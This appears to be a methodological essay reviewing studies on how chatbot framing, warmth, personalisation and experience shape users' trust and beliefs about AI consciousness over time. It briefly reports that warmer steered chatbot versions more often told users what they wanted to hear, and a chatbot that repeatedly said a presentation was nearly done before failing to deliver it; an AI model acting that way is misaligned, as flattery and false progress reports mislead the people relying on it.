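*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which about 2,000 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model, to create five versions of the chatbot, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager to form a relationship. The warm versions joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had their own experiences. Each participant talked to one version, chosen at random, about either personal wellbeing or British policy.

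After the last conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 whether AI assistants are really conscious, have feelings and are aware of their own existence. Most still thought that AI is not conscious, but people who had used the relationship-seeking versions gave ratings 4.93 points higher than people who had used the relationship-avoiding ones. In a parallel trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered the same questions about a month later. The difference between the groups was 0.88 points, which could easily be due to chance.

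If answers varied about as much in both trials, the gap between 4.93 and 0.88 is roughly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. However, Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other. One group also answered right after its twentieth conversation, while the other answered a month after its only one. A single conversation might have raised belief in AI consciousness for a day or a week, and the effect of 20 conversations might also fade within a month.

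### Renewed cues and one-off introductions

The relationship-seeking chatbot behaved like a person in every conversation, so participants who used it kept getting new reasons to think of AI as humanlike. The result therefore doesn't show that a first impression lasted, or even grew, despite the evidence. Unlike the chatbot's repeated behavior, an introduction happens only once, so its effect has to last through whatever the user experiences afterward.

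The same way of learning can make the effect of a chatbot's manner grow and the effect of an introduction shrink. Suppose Ines talks to a warm chatbot and Paul to a cold one, and both start with the same belief about AI consciousness. Each conversation moves their beliefs 5% of the remaining way towards the level their chatbot's manner suggests, and that level is 20 points higher for Ines. They differ by 1 point after one conversation and by 13 after 20. Now suppose instead that an introduction sets them 13 points apart and they then use the same neutral chatbot. If they learn at the same rate, the gap shrinks to 5 points after 20 conversations.

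Performance feedback would not have tested the belief either, because checking a chatbot's claims about British policy shows whether they are accurate but not whether the chatbot has feelings. Participants rated the warm and cold versions as equally helpful throughout the month, and they could do so whatever they believed about the chatbot's consciousness.

The trial also varied the system itself instead of its description. The versions performed about equally well on most standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, but the warmer ones more often told users what they wanted to hear. The trial therefore tested what happens when an AI keeps acting like a person, as a companion app does, and not how long the effect of a description lasts.

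Switching half the participants to a neutral version after the first week would separate the two. If people who had started with the warm version still believed more in AI consciousness three weeks after the switch, the early conversations would have had a lasting effect.

### Novelty

A cue can also weaken even when it is renewed. In the first session of the same trial, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session the advantage was only 4 points, because the relationship-seeking versions had become less engaging and the relationship-avoiding ones more engaging, at similar rates. By contrast, the relationship-seeking versions moved people about 14 points towards seeing the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool, and this difference did not change significantly over the four weekly measurements.

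Novelty can distort a study of framing if the way an AI is introduced creates excitement. If one group hears that an assistant is a breakthrough and another hears that it is a routine update, their ratings might converge over a month because the excitement wears off, even if nobody has learned how accurate the assistant is. Researchers could check this by giving performance feedback to a random half of each group. Excitement should fade with or without feedback, so any additional convergence in the half with feedback would come from evidence about the assistant's performance.

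Ratings can also rise for reasons unrelated to performance. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked with a language model about relationships every day for five days. One version of the model had no information about the user, another had access to earlier conversations, and a third had a summary of the user's answers to a long survey. In all three groups, people rated the model as more competent, more useful and closer to them over the five days, although nobody told them whether its advice was good. The analysis included only people who completed all five sessions, so dissatisfied participants dropping out cannot explain these increases.

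One early difference between the groups shrank. After the first session, people with either personalised version reported taking up less of the advice than people with the ordinary one. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know its user may feel intrusive at first. Their fitted trend shows the gap between the survey-based version and the ordinary one falling from 0.39 points to about 0.19 by the fifth session. The model kept personalising its replies every day, so people seem to have got used to it. A framing effect could fade in the same way, even if users see nothing that contradicts how the AI was introduced.

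### Expectations from another chatbot

People who have used one AI bring expectations to the next, much as they would after reading an introduction to it. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 110 people who already used an AI companion app, either Replika or Character.AI. Once a week for four weeks, participants talked to a new chatbot built on GPT-4.1, then rated it on the same 22 scales they had used for their own companion. The table shows how much lower the new chatbot scored on four of these scales.

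| Rating | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Agency (ability to think, plan and act) | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| User's engagement | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Intensity of the relationship | 0.92 | 1.17 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that from the third week, perceptions of the new chatbot converged towards those of people's own companions. The gap did narrow after the second week, but on intelligence, agency and most other ratings of the chatbot itself, it was still wider in week 4 than in week 1. People seem to have first assumed that the new chatbot was much like their own, then been disappointed, then partly changed their minds. The prediction that most of the converging ratings would match fully after two to four more conversations comes from extending a curve fitted to only four weeks of data.

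By the fourth week, only 84 people were still taking part, but disappointed people leaving would explain little of the recovery. For departures alone to account for the change in the intelligence rating, the 11 people who left between weeks 2 and 4 would need to have rated the new chatbot more than five points below their own companion in week 2, which is nearly the whole width of the seven-point scale.

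People who rated their own companion highly also tended to rate the new chatbot highly. Their past experience may have shaped their expectations, or they may give high ratings to everything. The researchers did not vary what participants were told about the new chatbot, so they could not separate these explanations. The chatbot was also less neutral than the word "generic" suggests, because its instructions began by describing it as an AI companion. Telling a randomly chosen half of the participants that the new chatbot used the same technology as their own companion would have made the study a test of framing.

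### Trust in tools for study and work

The 71 students in *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* first attended a lecture on GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and tried it on a small task. They then spent ten days using it to add a feature to a program of about 23,500 lines. After each stage, they reported whether their trust had changed during it.

| Stage | Trust rose | No change | Trust fell |
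|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture and first use | 49.3% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Ten-day project | 39.4% | 23.9% | 36.6% |

Trust fell more than twice as often after the project as after the first use, but it still rose slightly more often than it fell. Average agreement with the statement "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot" rose only slightly, from 2.96 out of 5 before the lecture to 3.08 after it and 3.15 after the project. Longer use seems to have divided the students' opinions more than it reduced their trust overall. Of those whose trust rose during the project, 57% mentioned correct code, and of those whose trust fell, 54% mentioned incorrect code.

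The first rise in trust cannot be attributed to a favourable introduction alone, because the first stage combined an explanation of how the assistant works, a demonstration that included some of its mistakes, and about 13 minutes of use. The later falls are also hard to attribute to experience alone, because the project was much harder than the first task. Even if students' trust after the lecture was exactly right for small tasks, the same assistant could have disappointed them on a large program.

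In a longer but much smaller study, *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university campus about AI in general, three times over about six months. On an eight-point scale, the average rating of AI's reliability rose from 4.1 to 5.0 and then stayed about level (4.9). The average rating of data safety fell from 5.9 to 5.5 and then to 4.9.

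The surveys had 21, 36 and 23 respondents, with some people leaving and others joining, and the researchers reported no significance tests. If we treat the surveys as separate groups, chance alone would produce a rise in reliability as large as the first one about one time in 40, and a fall in data safety as large as the overall one about one time in ten. Either change could also reflect differences in who answered.

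If the fall in data-safety ratings is real, it complicates the idea that people believe claims for longer when they can't test them through use. People can check some of a chatbot's answers, but using it rarely reveals what the company does with their data. News reports or conversations with colleagues could still have changed their minds. Over months, both people's own experience and what else they hear about AI can counteract a framing effect.

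*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics experts came to trust an AI more over time, even though they recognised its imperfections. The increase depended partly on how transparent and consistent the system was. Such a study cannot show what the experts would have thought of the AI if it had been introduced to them differently.

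### Early benefits and tolerance of failures

Good early experiences may also make people more tolerant of errors. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore in 2025 for *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*. All the main participants used AI chatbots every day. Many said AI had made them better able to shape their own lives, for example by helping them communicate at work or understand a child's diagnosis.

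Beacock and colleagues found that people often felt these gains strongly at first, and that later failures did little to change how much they valued the chatbot. One business owner used a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. Ten hours before the meeting, after repeatedly saying the work was nearly done, the chatbot failed to deliver it, and she had to do everything herself. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her in more important ways, including with leaving a religious cult.

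This tolerance of errors resembles what a flattering introduction might create, but it came from people's own experience of being helped. Continued use after a failure can also be sensible. Someone whose chatbot saves an hour on each of nine tasks and wastes three hours on the tenth still gains six hours. Continued use also doesn't show that trust survived. A medical student who had received a false figure in reply to a question about investing said that his trust could not be broken because he "never had it in the first place".

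The interviews also left out people who had tried AI and given it up, because participants had to be daily users. Someone who felt empowered in the first week and quit after a serious error in the second would have been excluded. Even if early benefits had no effect on how people react to errors, a sample of committed users would contain mostly people who had tolerated errors. To test whether early benefits have such an effect, researchers would have to recruit beginners, record their first impressions and follow everyone who stopped.

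The American study *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2022) followed 39 drivers who had recently bought their first car with adaptive cruise control. Over six months, their understanding of the system improved on average, mostly because they learned more about its limits. But drivers with little knowledge did not improve, and some understood less at the end than at the beginning. Some of these drivers were highly confident in what they knew.

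In the simulator experiment by Beggiato and Krems, by contrast, experience corrected the beliefs of drivers who had read a false description. Everyone drove the same route and met the same problems. Car owners decide when to switch cruise control on, and an owner who never uses it on winding roads will not discover how it behaves there. Misunderstandings may therefore last longer in ordinary driving than in a simulator. However, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety measured understanding, not trust, and did not assign drivers' initial knowledge at random, so those who started out knowing little about their car may also have been less interested in learning about it.

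### Who keeps using AI, and for what

Most long studies miss an unknown number of dissatisfied users. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports a survey of 1,182 Character.AI users, 439 of whom answered again about a year later. Of those who returned, 108 had stopped using chatbots. The share of the original group that had stopped could therefore be anywhere from 9%, if everyone who did not return was still using chatbots, to 72%, if they had all stopped. The researchers corrected statistically for who returned, but any such correction relies on assumptions about the people who did not.

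People who continue also choose what to ask. Suppose the tax assistant is right on 95% of simple questions and 65% of difficult ones. Ines has heard that it is an expert and asks equal numbers of each, so she sees 80% accuracy. Paul has heard that it is still learning and asks only simple questions, so he sees 95%. With the same priors as before, both expect 83% accuracy after 40 answers. After 100, Paul expects 89% and Ines 82%. The framing effect disappears and then reverses, although both have learned correctly from what they saw. If they had asked the same questions, Ines's estimate would still have been 10 percentage points higher than Paul's after 40 answers.

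In the last survey by Hümmer and colleagues, 74% of respondents said they used AI for difficult problems, 57% for simple ones and 48% for complex ones. People who turn to AI mainly when they are stuck will get more errors than people who use it for everything, and may be less able to recognise them. Some users also change tools. One person interviewed by Beacock and colleagues switched from ChatGPT to DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, when ChatGPT got stuck on a task. Long studies of framing therefore need to record what people asked, which system answered and how often they used it.

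### Changes to the model

An AI system can change during a long study. Kirk and colleagues ran their own model, so they could keep it the same for the whole trial, but people who use commercial chatbots may get a new model under the same name. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour had increased by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. A change in the model may therefore explain why someone rates a companion app as warmer after a year.

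What the respondents at the German campus were rating was even less stable, because they rated "AI" in general while changing which products they used. The share using Microsoft Copilot, for instance, rose from 38% to 47% and then fell to 26%. Their higher ratings of reliability could mean that experience had improved their opinion of AI, that the products had improved, or that they had switched to better ones.

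Random assignment solves part of this problem. If Ines and Paul get the same new model on the same day, an improvement should raise the trust of both, and the difference between them can still reveal a framing effect. But an update may change how much they rely on their past experience. After 40 answers to the same questions, the gap between their expectations has shrunk from 30 percentage points to 10. The gap keeps shrinking if they regard the new model as the same assistant, but it returns to 30 points if they regard it as a different one and go back to what they first heard about the assistant.

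An announcement that accompanies the update also introduces the assistant again. If Paul and Ines both read in it that the assistant is now an expert, Paul may raise his expectations to match hers, and the original framing effect will seem to have vanished on the day of the release. Researchers who cannot keep the model fixed could measure trust just before and after each update, to separate such a jump from the gradual effect of use.
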